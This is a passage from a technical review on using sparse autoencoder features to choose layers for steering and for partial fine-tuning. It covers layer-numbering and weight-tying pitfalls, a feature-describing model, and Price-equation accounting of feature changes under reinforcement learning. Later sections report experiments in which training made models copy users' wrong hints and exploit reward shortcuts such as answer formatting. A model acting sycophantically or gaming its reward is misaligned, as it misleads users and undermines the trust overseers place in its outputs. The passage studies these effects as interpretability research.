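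The best layer also varies from one input to the next. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, tested this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's persona and risky behaviours. They steered with directions computed from average activations, not with SAE features, so the evidence is indirect. For each question, they measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. Compared with using the best fixed layer for each behaviour, choosing the best layer for each question made this slope 55% steeper on average in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% steeper in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in the Llama model and 6.5 layers away in the Qwen model.

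These gains are upper limits, because Gadgil and colleagues found each question's best layer by trying every layer on that question. A layer chosen in hindsight can never do worse than a fixed layer, and some of the advantage probably reflects quirks of wording. The team also trained a small network to predict the layer from the question alone, and report that it consistently did better than a fixed layer, so at least part of the variation in the best layer is real.

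### Doubts about the SAEs themselves

Choosing layers by their SAE features assumes that these features reveal something about the model that simpler tools would miss. Lei and colleagues list several reasons for caution, including a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that classifiers built on SAE features do not consistently beat simple linear ones.

This objection is fairly strong when it comes to choosing a layer. If the researcher already has texts with and without the behaviour, a linear probe at each layer measures how well that layer represents it, without requiring an SAE for every layer. SAEs are more useful when the researcher does not know what to look for. Soubki and colleagues found ten features associated with right or wrong answers without deciding in advance what the features should represent, whereas a probe for correctness would have given them one combined direction. This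 supports using SAEs to find features more than it supports using them to rank layers.

Lei and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers produce features similar to those from trained models. Even an untrained network turns different words into different vectors, so an SAE can find features for particular words or kinds of text. A clear label or a high specificity ratio is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything about the subject. For example, number theory problems contain words like "divisor" and "remainder", and a feature for those words might score well in a network that has never learned arithmetic.

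Steering gives some protection against choosing features that would also appear in an untrained network, because such a network has no refusals or correct answers for a feature to change. Layer scores based only on activations lack this protection. To check them, one could compute the same scores on a randomly initialised copy of the model, with SAEs trained on that copy, and trust only the layers that score clearly higher in the real model.

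A third doubt is whether an SAE's interpretability predicts how useful it is for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each for interpretability and steering. The interpretability score was the accuracy of the feature labels on new texts. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but −0.22 among those with about 520 active features per token, which is compatible with no relation. When the researchers kept only the features with strong effects on the next token, the overall correlation fell to about zero.

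These correlations give a reason not to assume that the layer with the most interpretable features is the best one to use. They don't show whether it is, because they compare whole SAEs, all trained on one middle layer per model.

An earlier benchmark found that simple methods steer models better than SAE features do. But in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), several configurations with better labels and more carefully selected features steered about as well as a LoRA adapter. SAE features may therefore have done worse in the benchmark partly because they were poorly chosen. The experiments in *Steering LLMs?* mainly used layer 32 of Gemma-2-9b, which the team chose in advance because it lies in the second half of the model, so the results don't help with choosing a layer.

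Any of these scores could also be peculiar to one SAE. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests for this by repeating its analysis with a second SAE at the same place in the model but with a different number of features. The second SAE must be reasonably good. For GPT-2, the available alternative left 73% of the variation in the activations unexplained, above the study's limit of 28%, so the team excluded it. Gemma models have several public SAEs for each layer, so a researcher could easily check whether the same layers score highest with each SAE.

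### Which layer to train above

A layer that is good for reading or steering a concept may not be the right one to train above. Reading tests measure whether the information is present at layer L. If it is, the layers above don't have to compute it. But information in the residual stream usually stays available for many layers, so the test rarely identifies a single best layer. In DREAM, sentiment is about equally readable at layers 13 and 23, but freezing up to layer 13 leaves 14 layers to train, while freezing up to layer 23 leaves four. Other things being equal, the earliest layer at which the concept is clearly readable seems the better choice.

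Steering tests measure whether the existing upper layers respond to a feature. Training will change those layers, so L may still be suitable even if the result is poor. Zhou and colleagues found steering at layers 5 to 7 of SEDD relatively weak, but training the layers above might make them use the same features more, as fine-tuning apparently did with the backtracking direction in Ward and colleagues' study. A good result is more informative because it shows that the upper layers can already use the feature to produce the behaviour, so a small amount of training may be enough.

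Wang and Koehn's results show that a steering test can be badly misleading. Layers 6 and 47 scored almost the same, but training above layer 6 could change 41 layers, while training above layer 47 could change only the final conversion into token scores.

Selecting scattered layers, as Lei and colleagues did, raises a further problem. Their score uses the residual stream at the output of a layer, which contains everything that earlier layers added. Suppose a number theory feature is very active after layer 14. In the notation used earlier, h₁₄ = h₁₃ + F₁₄(h₁₃), and if e is the feature's row of the SAE's encoder matrix, then before the offset and the function σ its input is

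e · h₁₄ = e · h₁₃ + e · F₁₄(h₁₃).

If the first term is 5 and the second is 0.2, nearly all of the signal came from earlier layers. If the values are reversed, layer 14 produced nearly all of it. The specificity score is the same in both cases, but only the second gives much reason to think that layer 14's own weights are responsible for the signal. Calculating the two terms separately would take little compute and would make the score a better guide to which weights to change.

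This distinction matters less when training the layers above a chosen layer L, because all of them can change. The variation that Gadgil and colleagues found is also less of a problem than it is for steering, which adds a direction at one layer. Training can alter the response to one question at layer 15 and to another at layer 25, as long as both are above L. This favours a fairly low L for changing behaviour. But measuring features during training, as Soubki and colleagues did, requires an L high enough for the features of interest to exist there, even if that leaves fewer layers to train.

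A more direct test is to choose several candidate layers L, train only the layers above each one on the same data, and compare how the resulting models behave. If every trained layer gets an adapter of the same size, a lower L means more trainable weights. A fair comparison should therefore keep the total constant, for example by using rank 16 on 10 layers and rank 8 on 20.

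## Setting up training above the selected layer

After choosing L, a researcher has to tell the training software which weights to change. This takes only a few settings, but a wrong one can break the guarantee that features at L keep their activations on fixed text, and training will still look normal. The steps are:

1. Match the SAE's layer to the software's numbering, and read the residual stream at the output of that layer.
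2. Freeze the token vectors and every layer up to and including L.
3. Put adapters on layers L+1 and above, or unfreeze those layers' own weights.
4. Decide whether to train the final normalisation, which rescales the vector after the last layer, and the output matrix, which converts it into scores for the next token.
5. Train for a few steps, then confirm that the activations at L on a fixed set of texts are identical to the original model's.

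### Matching the layer numbers

Researchers often add LoRA adapters with Hugging Face's PEFT library, which has a setting that takes a list of layer numbers. According to the documentation for MindNLP, which has its own version of PEFT, this setting puts adapters only on the listed layers. For a related type of adapter, the same setting works only if the user also lists the names of the matrices to adapt, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*.

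The software numbers layers from 0, so a 24-layer model has layers 0 to 23. If the SAE's publisher also counts from 0, the adapters for a layer 12 SAE go on layers 13 to 23, as in Soubki and colleagues' Qwen experiment. If the publisher counts from 1, its "layer 12" is layer 11 in the software, and the adapters can start at layer 12.

Confusing the two can lead a researcher to start the adapters one layer too low. This puts an adapter on L itself, so every feature at L's output can change. Starting them one layer too high leaves one fewer layer to train, but the guarantee still holds.

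A second off-by-one error can happen when reading the activations. Many programs return the residual stream as a list. EasyDeL, a library with its own version of Gemma 3, documents a list with one entry for the token vectors followed by one for each layer. A 24-layer model therefore gives 25 entries, and entry 12 is the output of layer 11. A researcher who feeds entry 12 to an SAE trained on layer 12 is giving it activations from the wrong layer.

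Comparing activations before and after training won't reveal this error, because layer 11 is also frozen and its activations won't change. The SAE will probably reconstruct them worse than it should, though, so comparing its reconstruction error with the published figure before training is a useful check. Meng and colleagues avoided the list by attaching a small function directly to the selected layer to change its output as the model ran.

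### The output matrix

The final normalisation comes after the last layer, so training it cannot affect activations at L. Training the output matrix cannot affect them either, unless it shares its weights with the token embedding matrix.

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that share the input and output embedding matrices, and Llama 3 and Qwen3 among the larger models that keep them separate. Sharing saves the largest fraction of parameters in small models, since the two matrices account for over 73% of the parameters in Pythia 70M but about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. According to NVIDIA's *Model Quirks*, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 share the weights only in models below 2 billion parameters, while Gemma 3 shares them at every size. Shared weights are therefore hard to avoid in SAE work, because the largest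 public suite of SAEs is for Gemma 3.

In a model with shared weights, code that unfreezes the output matrix also unfreezes the token vectors, since they are the same numbers in memory. PEFT can also train the output matrix in full, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes. By default, according to PEFT's page on LoRA, the library then treats the two matrices as separate, so training changes the output matrix but not the token vectors, and the guarantee holds. It fails if the user turns on a setting that keeps the two matrices the same during training.

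A separately trained output matrix can be lost when the model is saved and reloaded. In *Question about lm_head weights in Gemma-2-9b-it model*, mjkmain asked why Gemma 2's weight files contained no output matrix, and the answer was that the model shares those weights with its token vectors by default. If a researcher saves the model without changing that default, the software may replace the trained matrix with the token vectors when it next loads the model.

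Two other PEFT settings can change activations at L. One trains every bias term in the model, including any in the layers up to L. The other trains the vectors of selected tokens, usually new ones added by the researcher, which changes the activations on any text that contains those tokens.

The simplest choice is to leave the output matrix frozen. PEFT's shorthand for adapting all linear matrices already excludes it.

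### Checking the result

LoRA adapters have no effect until they are trained, so a comparison made just after adding them will succeed even if one is on layer 3 by mistake. The researcher should train for at least a few steps before comparing.

The activations at L should then match exactly, since the frozen layers do the same calculation on the same numbers. The texts must be run in the same batches both times, because different batch sizes can cause tiny rounding differences. If the activations don't match, the researcher can compare them layer by layer from the bottom. A difference in the token vectors suggests that training changed an output matrix that shares its weights with the token embeddings. If the first difference is at L, the adapters probably start one layer too low.

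### What the restriction saves

Suppose a model has 24 equal layers, and running one layer forwards takes one unit of compute. In each layer, the backward pass normally passes the error signal down to the layer below and works out how to change the weights. Each step takes about one unit. With LoRA, the second step takes very little compute because it involves only the thin matrices A and B, so the backward pass takes about one unit per layer.

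| Setup | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all 24 layers | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Adapters on the top 11 layers | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Adapters on the top 11 layers, with stored activations at L | 11 | 11 | 22 |

Training only the top 11 layers therefore takes about 27% less work. Storing the activations at L raises the saving to 54%, but only from the second pass over the data, because the model has to compute them during the first. Over three passes, the total is 35 + 22 + 22 = 79 units, compared with 144 for training all the layers, which saves 45%.

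Storage can be a problem. Each token's vector in Qwen3.5-2B has 2,048 numbers and takes about 4 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so ten million tokens would need about 41 gigabytes.

If the researcher trains the layers' own weights instead of adapters, the backward pass takes two units per layer. The total falls 36%, from 72 units to 46.

These estimates leave out the output matrix, which every setup has to run. In a small model with a large vocabulary, this matrix takes a sizeable share of the computation, so the real savings are smaller than estimated.

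The amount of computation in the backward pass depends on the lowest trained layer and hardly at all on how many layers are trained. If only layer 13 has an adapter, the error signal must still pass through layers 23 to 14 to reach it, so the total is still about 35 units. Training only layer 23 would take about 25 units.

### Training a model to describe features

The clearest example of this setup is SAEVerbalizer, a model that Meng and colleagues trained to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone, without the texts that activate it.

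They had good reason to try, given the quality of existing labels. They examined 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. For 155 of the features, the texts that activated them most strongly had no clear pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label, or 11.5% of all 200.

The team still needed labels for training, so they had a language model score Neuronpedia's labels and kept those that were specific and matched the activating texts. They then gave a Gemma 3 chat model the same short prompt for every feature, ending with "The target concept is:". At the output of the selected layer, they added the feature's decoder direction v to the residual stream x at the last four tokens of the prompt:

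x′ = x + 0.2 · n · v/‖v‖.

Here n is the average length of the residual vectors at those four tokens, so the added vector is always a fifth of that length. Training rewarded the model for producing the feature's label.

The team froze the token embeddings as well as the layers up to L. They trained the later layers, the final normalisation and the output matrix in full, without LoRA. The largest runs took about two hours on four GPUs.

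They gave two reasons for freezing the rest. First, only the layers after L process the added direction. Lower layers process the prompt, which is the same for every feature, and the words of the description so far, so they can learn about the feature only from those words. Second, the decoder directions belong to the original model's residual stream at L.

The team also wanted the 27-billion-parameter model to describe features from smaller Gemma models, so they fitted a linear map from the smaller models' activations to the original large model's activations at layer 16. Because training had left layer 16 unchanged, they reused the map with the trained model. For features from a 1-billion-parameter model, this gave slightly better descriptions than training the small model itself (18.2% agreement with the reference labels, compared with 17.6%). For features from a 4-billion-parameter model,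 it gave worse ones (32.8% compared with 37.6%).

### How well the descriptions matched

Agreement is the share of test features for which a language model judged that the new description matched the Neuronpedia label. The matching standard was lenient, so a broader, narrower or closely associated concept counted as a match. The table shows the results after training on 12,000 features and testing on 1,000 others that had passed the same quality filter.

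| Gemma 3 model | Selected layer | Layers above | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7 | 18 | 19.6% |
| 1 billion | 13 | 12 | 18.7% |
| 1 billion | 17 | 8 | 8.9% |
| 1 billion | 22 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 billion | 9 | 24 | 32.9% |
| 4 billion | 17 | 16 | 29.4% |
| 4 billion | 22 | 11 | 21.9% |
| 4 billion | 29 | 4 | 11.2% |
| 27 billion | 16 | 45 | 48.1% |
| 27 billion | 31 | 30 | 39.4% |
| 27 billion | 40 | 21 | 40.3% |
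| 27 billion | 53 | 8 | 24.5% |

Training on 48,000 features raised the largest model's agreement with the labels at layer 16 from 1.6% to 52.3%. So training only the layers above L taught the model a skill it almost entirely lacked. The low agreement before training also suggests that the judge did not approve answers regardless of whether they were right, although a stricter check would be to give the judge the trained model's descriptions paired with the wrong features.

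A match with Neuronpedia does not prove that a description is right, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Neuronpedia's labels come from texts that activate the feature, so the trained model may learn some of the labels' faults. In a few hand-picked cases, the model's descriptions were better than Neuronpedia's. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the model called it "forever", which is the word on which the feature is most active in every example.

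### Depth and capacity

Agreement generally falls as L gets higher, but the table cannot show why. A higher L leaves fewer layers to train and fewer layers, trained or not, to turn the added direction into words. Each layer also has its own SAE, whose features may be harder or easier to describe. Meng and colleagues mention the amount of computation after L and the differences between SAEs as possible explanations. They ran each setup only once.

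A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the lower agreement at layer 53. Doubling the data there raised agreement only from 24.5% to 26.7%, while at layer 16 as few as 1,500 training features gave 36.4%.

The number of layers above L does not fully explain the scores. In the largest model, setting L to 31 or 40 gave about the same score, although the first leaves 30 layers to train and the second leaves 21. The largest model also scored higher with eight trainable layers than the smallest did with 18, but those eight layers contain more weights than the entire smallest model.

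An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the SAE and the added direction at layer 16 and training only the top eight layers, 54 to 61, which were also the trainable layers in the layer 53 experiment. If agreement fell from 48.1% to about 25%, the number of trainable layers would probably explain most of the gap. If it stayed near 48%, the cause would more likely be the SAE or the number of layers that process the direction.

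### Two gaps in the experiment

The first gap is whether the token vectors and the output matrix shared weights during training. Meng and colleagues list the token vectors as frozen and the output matrix as trained, but in Gemma 3 these are normally the same weights. Both can be true only if the code made a separate copy of the output matrix, which the paper does not mention. If the weights stayed shared and trainable, training changed the token vectors and could have changed the activations at layer 16. If they stayed shared and frozen, the layer 16 activations did not change, but the output matrix was never trained.

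The agreement scores can't show whether layer 16 changed, because the model could have learned the task in any of these cases. The team inferred from the frozen layers that layer 16 was unchanged, and did not report comparing its activations before and after training. Anyone reusing the method should compare them, especially before applying a map fitted to the original model.

The second gap is that they never trained all the layers for comparison. Their two reasons for freezing are sensible, but the experiment doesn't show whether full-layer fine-tuning would have given better or worse descriptions, or made no difference. They also didn't test whether the trained models could still do other tasks. Finally, they set the candidate layers in advance, using the standard depths in Gemma Scope 2, so the experiment provides little evidence about choosing L by its features.

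### Training only the next layer

Chen and colleagues trained adapters to offset the damage from inserting an SAE, and their results provide some evidence on how many of the layers above L need training. They used 15 million tokens of ordinary text, and their adapters had at most 3% as many parameters as the model.

In Gemma-2-2B, an adapter on only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. A single adapter gave less benefit the further it was from the SAE.

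This result makes sense for their task because the SAE introduces an error at a known place, and the next layer can correct it before it affects later layers. Consistent with this, the activations in later layers moved slightly closer to those of the original model. Teaching a model to describe features or refuse requests may instead need changes in many layers. Training only layer L+1 would also save little computation, for the reason given above, though it would change fewer weights.

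The average improvement hides a lot of variation. Predictions got worse on 37% of tokens, even though they improved overall. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the adapters recovered only about a quarter to a third of the accuracy lost by inserting the SAE:

| Gemma 2 model | Original | SAE inserted | SAE and adapters | Adapters, SAE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
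| 9 billion | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| 27 billion | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The last column is more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, because it shows how the adapters affect the model once the SAE is removed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adapters do not harm general ability. This is mostly fair, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points, slightly more than sampling error would usually explain. The same model gained 0.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, so there is no sign of general damage. However, this is an easy test of side effects, because the adapters were trained to match the original model's predictions. Training a model to behave differently is more likely to cause side effects.

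## Tracking a feature while reinforcement learning changes only the layers above it

Reinforcement learning trains a model to give more of the answers that earn a reward, such as correct ones. This training may also make other properties of those answers more or less common. Soubki and colleagues asked how training for correct answers changes a property that the reward does not measure. They call such a property a hitchhiker trait and compare it to the floppy ears and curled tails that appeared within a few generations when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness.

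Any property with a numerical score can serve as a trait, including the activation of an SAE feature.

### The Price equation

Consider one update during training. Let P(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a before the update, and P′(a) the probability afterwards. Let s(a) and s′(a) be the trait's score on that answer before and after. The trait's average before the update is

T = sum of P(a) s(a) over all answers.

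The probability ratio

ω(a) = P′(a) / P(a)

is 1.4 for an answer that the update made 40% more likely. The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω over the old model's answers is exactly 1. With E for an average over the old model's answers, the trait's new average is

T′ = sum of P′(a) s′(a) = E[ω s′].

Now write the new score as the old score plus its change, s′ = s + Δs:

T′ − T = E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs].

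Because E[ω] = 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s, which gives

T′ − T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when answers with high trait scores become more likely. E[ω Δs] is the transmission term, the average change in the score of the same text, weighted towards answers that the new model is more likely to produce.

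Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and two of them have the trait:

| Answer | Probability before | Trait score | Ratio ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The trait's average rises by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6. The covariance of ω and s is also 0.1, because the average of ωs is (1.4 + 1.0)/4 = 0.6 and the product of their averages is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

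If the update also changes the lower layers, so that the score on answer A falls from 1 to 0.8, the transmission term is 0.25 × 1.4 × (−0.2) = −0.07 and the new average is 0.53. A researcher who saw only the rise of 0.03 would not know that selection had added 0.10.

With adapters only above the SAE's layer, Δs is zero for every text, so the transmission term disappears and the whole change comes from selection. The restriction in this study therefore makes it possible to measure selection alone.

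### From an identity to a prediction

The Price equation holds for any change because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, discusses critics who liken it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the equation is valuable because it defines selection precisely, not because it forecasts. It cannot forecast because the covariance may be different in the next generation, as *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* explains. In training, calculating ω also requires the updated model's probabilities, so nobody can do it before the update. Soubki and colleagues accept this and describe the equation as a form of accounting.

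Whether a trait that goes with correct answers will become more common is a separate question, because the equation contains ω and not the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, connect the two for an idealised kind of training. They assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between earning a high reward r and staying close to the original model. Then ω = e^(βr)/Z, where β measures how hard training pushes towards the reward and Z makes the average ratio equal to 1. For a trait whose scores don't change, the average on one prompt changes by

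Cov(s, e^(βr)) / Z,

which is approximately β Cov(s, r) when β is small. So under gentle training, a trait rises if it goes with higher reward among the original model's answers to the same prompt.

A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones makes this simpler still. In the idealised case, all correct answers to a question become more likely by the same factor. If the share of correct answers goes from p to p′, the trait's average changes by

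(p′ − p) × (average score on correct answers − average score on wrong answers).

For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and the trait averages 0.5 on correct answers and 0.3 on wrong ones, its overall average rises by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The comparison has to be between answers to the same question, because training does not change which questions people ask. A feature that ranked highly only because it is active on easy questions would therefore not become more common during training.

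### The feature experiment

Soubki and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3.5-2B on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They tracked the fifteen features described earlier, including the five controls, and measured all changes on 500 questions from the test set.

Each update used 32 questions with eight sampled answers each. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the reward gives no signal. A small penalty discouraged large changes from the model's original probabilities. The team ran 20 updates and repeated the run three times with the same features.

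They trained only rank-16 adapters, which they put on every linear matrix in layers 13 to 23, counting from 0. At every update, they also ran a fixed set of answers through the model and required the layer-12 feature scores to stay within 0.0001 of their starting values, a check that Meng and colleagues did not report.

Soubki and colleagues give no reason for using layer 12. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for all 24 layers of this model, so they could have chosen any layer with others above it. Layer 12 is near the middle and leaves 11 layers to train. The difference in layer numbering may also matter. If the SAE files count layers from 1, as the list in *Qwen-Scope* does, the SAE for "layer 12" was trained one layer below where they used it, and its features would be less reliable.

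For each update, the team sampled 512 answers from the model before the update, calculated each answer's probability under the old and new models, and computed the covariance. They then measured the actual change using two other sets of 512 answers, one from each model.

The calculated and measured changes agreed closely. Across the ten features associated with correct or wrong answers, their correlation averaged 0.98 over the three runs, and the slope averaged 1.02, where 1 means the changes also match in size. The largest changes came early, so a few updates could have produced most of this agreement. Without the first three updates, the correlation was still 0.97 and the slope was 1.11.

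This agreement shows that 512 samples were enough to estimate the covariance and that nothing else was moving the features. It is not evidence for a theory of how training works, because the equation is an identity. The team had already tested the sampling in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where they could calculate the exact change. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimated total change was within about 0.005 of the true one.

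During training, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The controls mostly stayed near their starting levels, though some moved temporarily. So a feature's correlation with correctness before training predicted which way it would move, as Shapira and colleagues' result suggests it should. But this evidence comes from ten extreme features, and all three runs started from the same model.

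The features also stopped changing after about three to five updates, while accuracy on the training questions kept improving. Accuracy averaged 16% over the first three batches and 63% over the last three. If training had made all correct answers more likely by the same factor, the features would have kept changing as accuracy rose. The later improvement must have come mainly from changes that these ten features do not track.

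### The same training in every layer

Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment with adapters on all 24 layers and everything else unchanged. Training could now change the features' activations on a fixed text, so comparing the two experiments shows how much transmission freezing the lower layers had removed.

For the first three updates, they measured the two terms directly, without probability ratios. They scored 512 answers from the original model using the original layers, then scored 512 answers from the updated model, first with the original layers and then with the updated ones. Selection is the difference between the scores of the two sets of answers when both are scored with the original layers. Transmission is the difference between the two scores for the updated model's answers. The table gives averages over the three runs for four of the features.

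| Feature | Association before training | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30882 | Correct answers | +0.441 | +0.037 | +0.478 |
| 27505 | Correct answers | +0.100 | −0.151 | −0.051 |
| 22348 | Wrong answers | −0.827 | −0.033 | −0.860 |
| 10288 | None (control) | −0.044 | +0.005 | −0.039 |

Feature 27505 gives the strongest reason for freezing the layers that compute it. In all three runs, the model gave more of the answers on which the feature was originally active (selection), but the updated layers produced lower activations on those answers (transmission), so the feature's average fell. The average alone would wrongly suggest that training had selected against the feature. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects excluded zero in each run.

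This fresh measurement was needed because the earlier estimates for the same three updates were unreliable. The model had changed so much that a few answers with very large probability ratios dominated the average, so the 512 samples were worth only about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The fresh samples confirmed the opposite signs for feature 27505, but showed that some of the earlier estimates for other features were noticeably inaccurate.

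Over the whole run, transmission was on average 55% as large as the observed change for the five features associated with correct answers, but only 2% as large for the five associated with wrong answers. One likely reason is that transmission is averaged over the updated model's answers, so if those answers rarely activate a feature, the new layers have little activation to change. Freezing therefore made little difference to the measurement of features that were disappearing, but a large difference for some that were becoming more common.

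The comparison only partly shows whether features move differently under full-layer fine-tuning. It separates selection from transmission when all the layers can change, but freezing the lower layers may also alter which answers the model learns to give. The models trained in every layer improved faster. Their accuracy on training batches, not held-out questions, averaged 31% over the first three batches and 70% over the last three. They also had adapters on more than twice as many layers, so the difference may come from how many weights were trained rather than which layers they were in.

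### What the features may have tracked

Soubki and colleagues did not label the features, because the accounting works without labels. But given how they graded answers, some of the features may have little to do with arithmetic.

The prompt contained four worked examples, each with a question, a solution and a line beginning "Answer:", followed by the question to solve. After solving the problem, a base model often continues the pattern by inventing and answering another question. The grader took the last "Answer:", so if the model finished an extra question, the grader would read that answer instead of the one to the original question. Learning to stop after the first answer would raise the reward quickly without any improvement in arithmetic.

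This would explain why accuracy started so low and why the features changed so early. A feature active on the wording of a new question would correlate with wrong answers at first, then fade within a few updates as the model learned to stop.

The controls give some support to this explanation. In all three runs with adapters on every layer, selection lowered the scores of all five control features, although two of the fifteen decreases were within sampling error. If these features were neutral, some scores should have risen and others fallen. Shorter answers would tend to lower the scores of most features, including unrelated ones, because each score was a maximum over the answer. Comparing answer lengths before and after training would be an easy way to test this.

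Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a small Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics with GRPO and examined the features that changed. The features that became more active mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, while features for the people, objects and units in the problems became less active. Early in training, the model improved mainly at putting its answer in the required format, and about 86% of the increase in feature activation came in the first 50 steps. Gains in reasoning took longer and were smaller.

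Du and colleagues also offer an alternative to freezing that lets all the layers train. They trained a single SAE per layer on activations pooled from the original model and all the later checkpoints, then used it to measure every checkpoint, so each feature's direction stayed the same throughout the comparison. They read the features at the last token of each prompt, so they compared checkpoints on the same text, and the changes they found are what Soubki and colleagues would call transmission. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. As in Chopra's experiments, the lower layers changed less.

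### Whether the features affect the answers

The Price equation gives the same result whether a feature helps the model answer correctly or merely accompanies correct answers. Soubki and colleagues did not steer the model with any of their features, so their experiment can't show whether the features cause any of the improvement.

Du and colleagues tested this by taking the directions of the features that training had strengthened and adding them to the original model at layer 27. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share in the required format, correct or not, rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. Adding random directions did not have the same effect.

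So these features can cause the change in format. This is not very surprising, because layer 27 is the model's last, and adding a direction there mostly makes certain tokens more likely, as in Wang and Koehn's test at layer 47. The features that Soubki and colleagues tracked at layer 12 had 11 trainable layers above them, so those features could have quite different effects.

Reasoning was harder to reproduce. Du and colleagues found a small group of arithmetic features whose removal clearly reduced the trained model's accuracy, while removing comparable formatting features or random ones had almost no effect. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only a small part of the improvement from training. A feature may therefore be necessary for a skill without being enough to produce it.

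### Sycophancy, which needs no frozen layers

The transmission term is also zero for any trait that depends only on the text. An answer that agrees with the user's suggestion still agrees after the model's weights change. Soubki and colleagues could therefore use adapters on every layer to study sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and other runs had no hints. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong option. A difference of 0 means the hint had no effect, and 1 means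 the model always copied it.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, were almost unaffected by the hint at the end of training. The total change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

Copying the hint differs from a fox's floppy ears because copying itself raises the reward. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing, even though the reward is not defined in terms of the hint. A trait like this is easier to anticipate than one that merely accompanies correct answers, because a researcher can ask in advance which shortcuts would earn the reward.

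Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy with rewards learned from human preferences, where the reward can favour agreement. On questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses with publicly available reward models. For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as their equation predicts.

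Soubki and colleagues suggest that hitchhiking could also cause emergent misalignment, but they did not test their models for broad harmful behaviour. Their sycophancy experiment does not show how restricting the trained layers affects behaviour, because every layer had an adapter.

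## Which behaviours change when only the upper layers are trained

The experiments in this section are only indirect evidence about choosing layers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because none of them did so. But they compare training at different depths, which few of the SAE studies have done. Training the last few layers was enough to make one model answer in the right language. In a second model, it gave worse arithmetic results than training every layer. In a third, it did not lead the model to describe its own learned preferences accurately.

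### A hypothesis

Many of these results fit the explanation that training the upper layers can change how a model uses and expresses information available at layer L, but cannot add information that the frozen layers never computed.

The reasoning starts from the fact that the upper layers receive the text only through the residual stream at L. Write h(text) for that stream, taken at every token, and U for everything the upper layers compute. Then

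output = U(h(text)).

Training changes U but not h. If two texts produced exactly the same stream at L, the model would respond to both in the same way, no matter how U was trained.

Taken strictly, this limit rarely matters. Different texts nearly always produce different streams, and U is a stack of transformer layers that can compute what is missing at L if enough layers remain. The hypothesis is therefore more useful as a claim about difficulty, which predicts that training above L should work well when the information is already there in a usable form and worse when a few remaining layers have to compute it.

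"Information" here means information about the input text. It excludes new facts, which training can store in the upper layers' own weights.

The hypothesis is also hard to falsify, because one can explain any result of training the upper layers after the fact by saying that the information was or wasn't available. A proper test would use a probe or an SAE feature to measure what is readable at L before training, and then predict the result. Most of the studies below did not do this.

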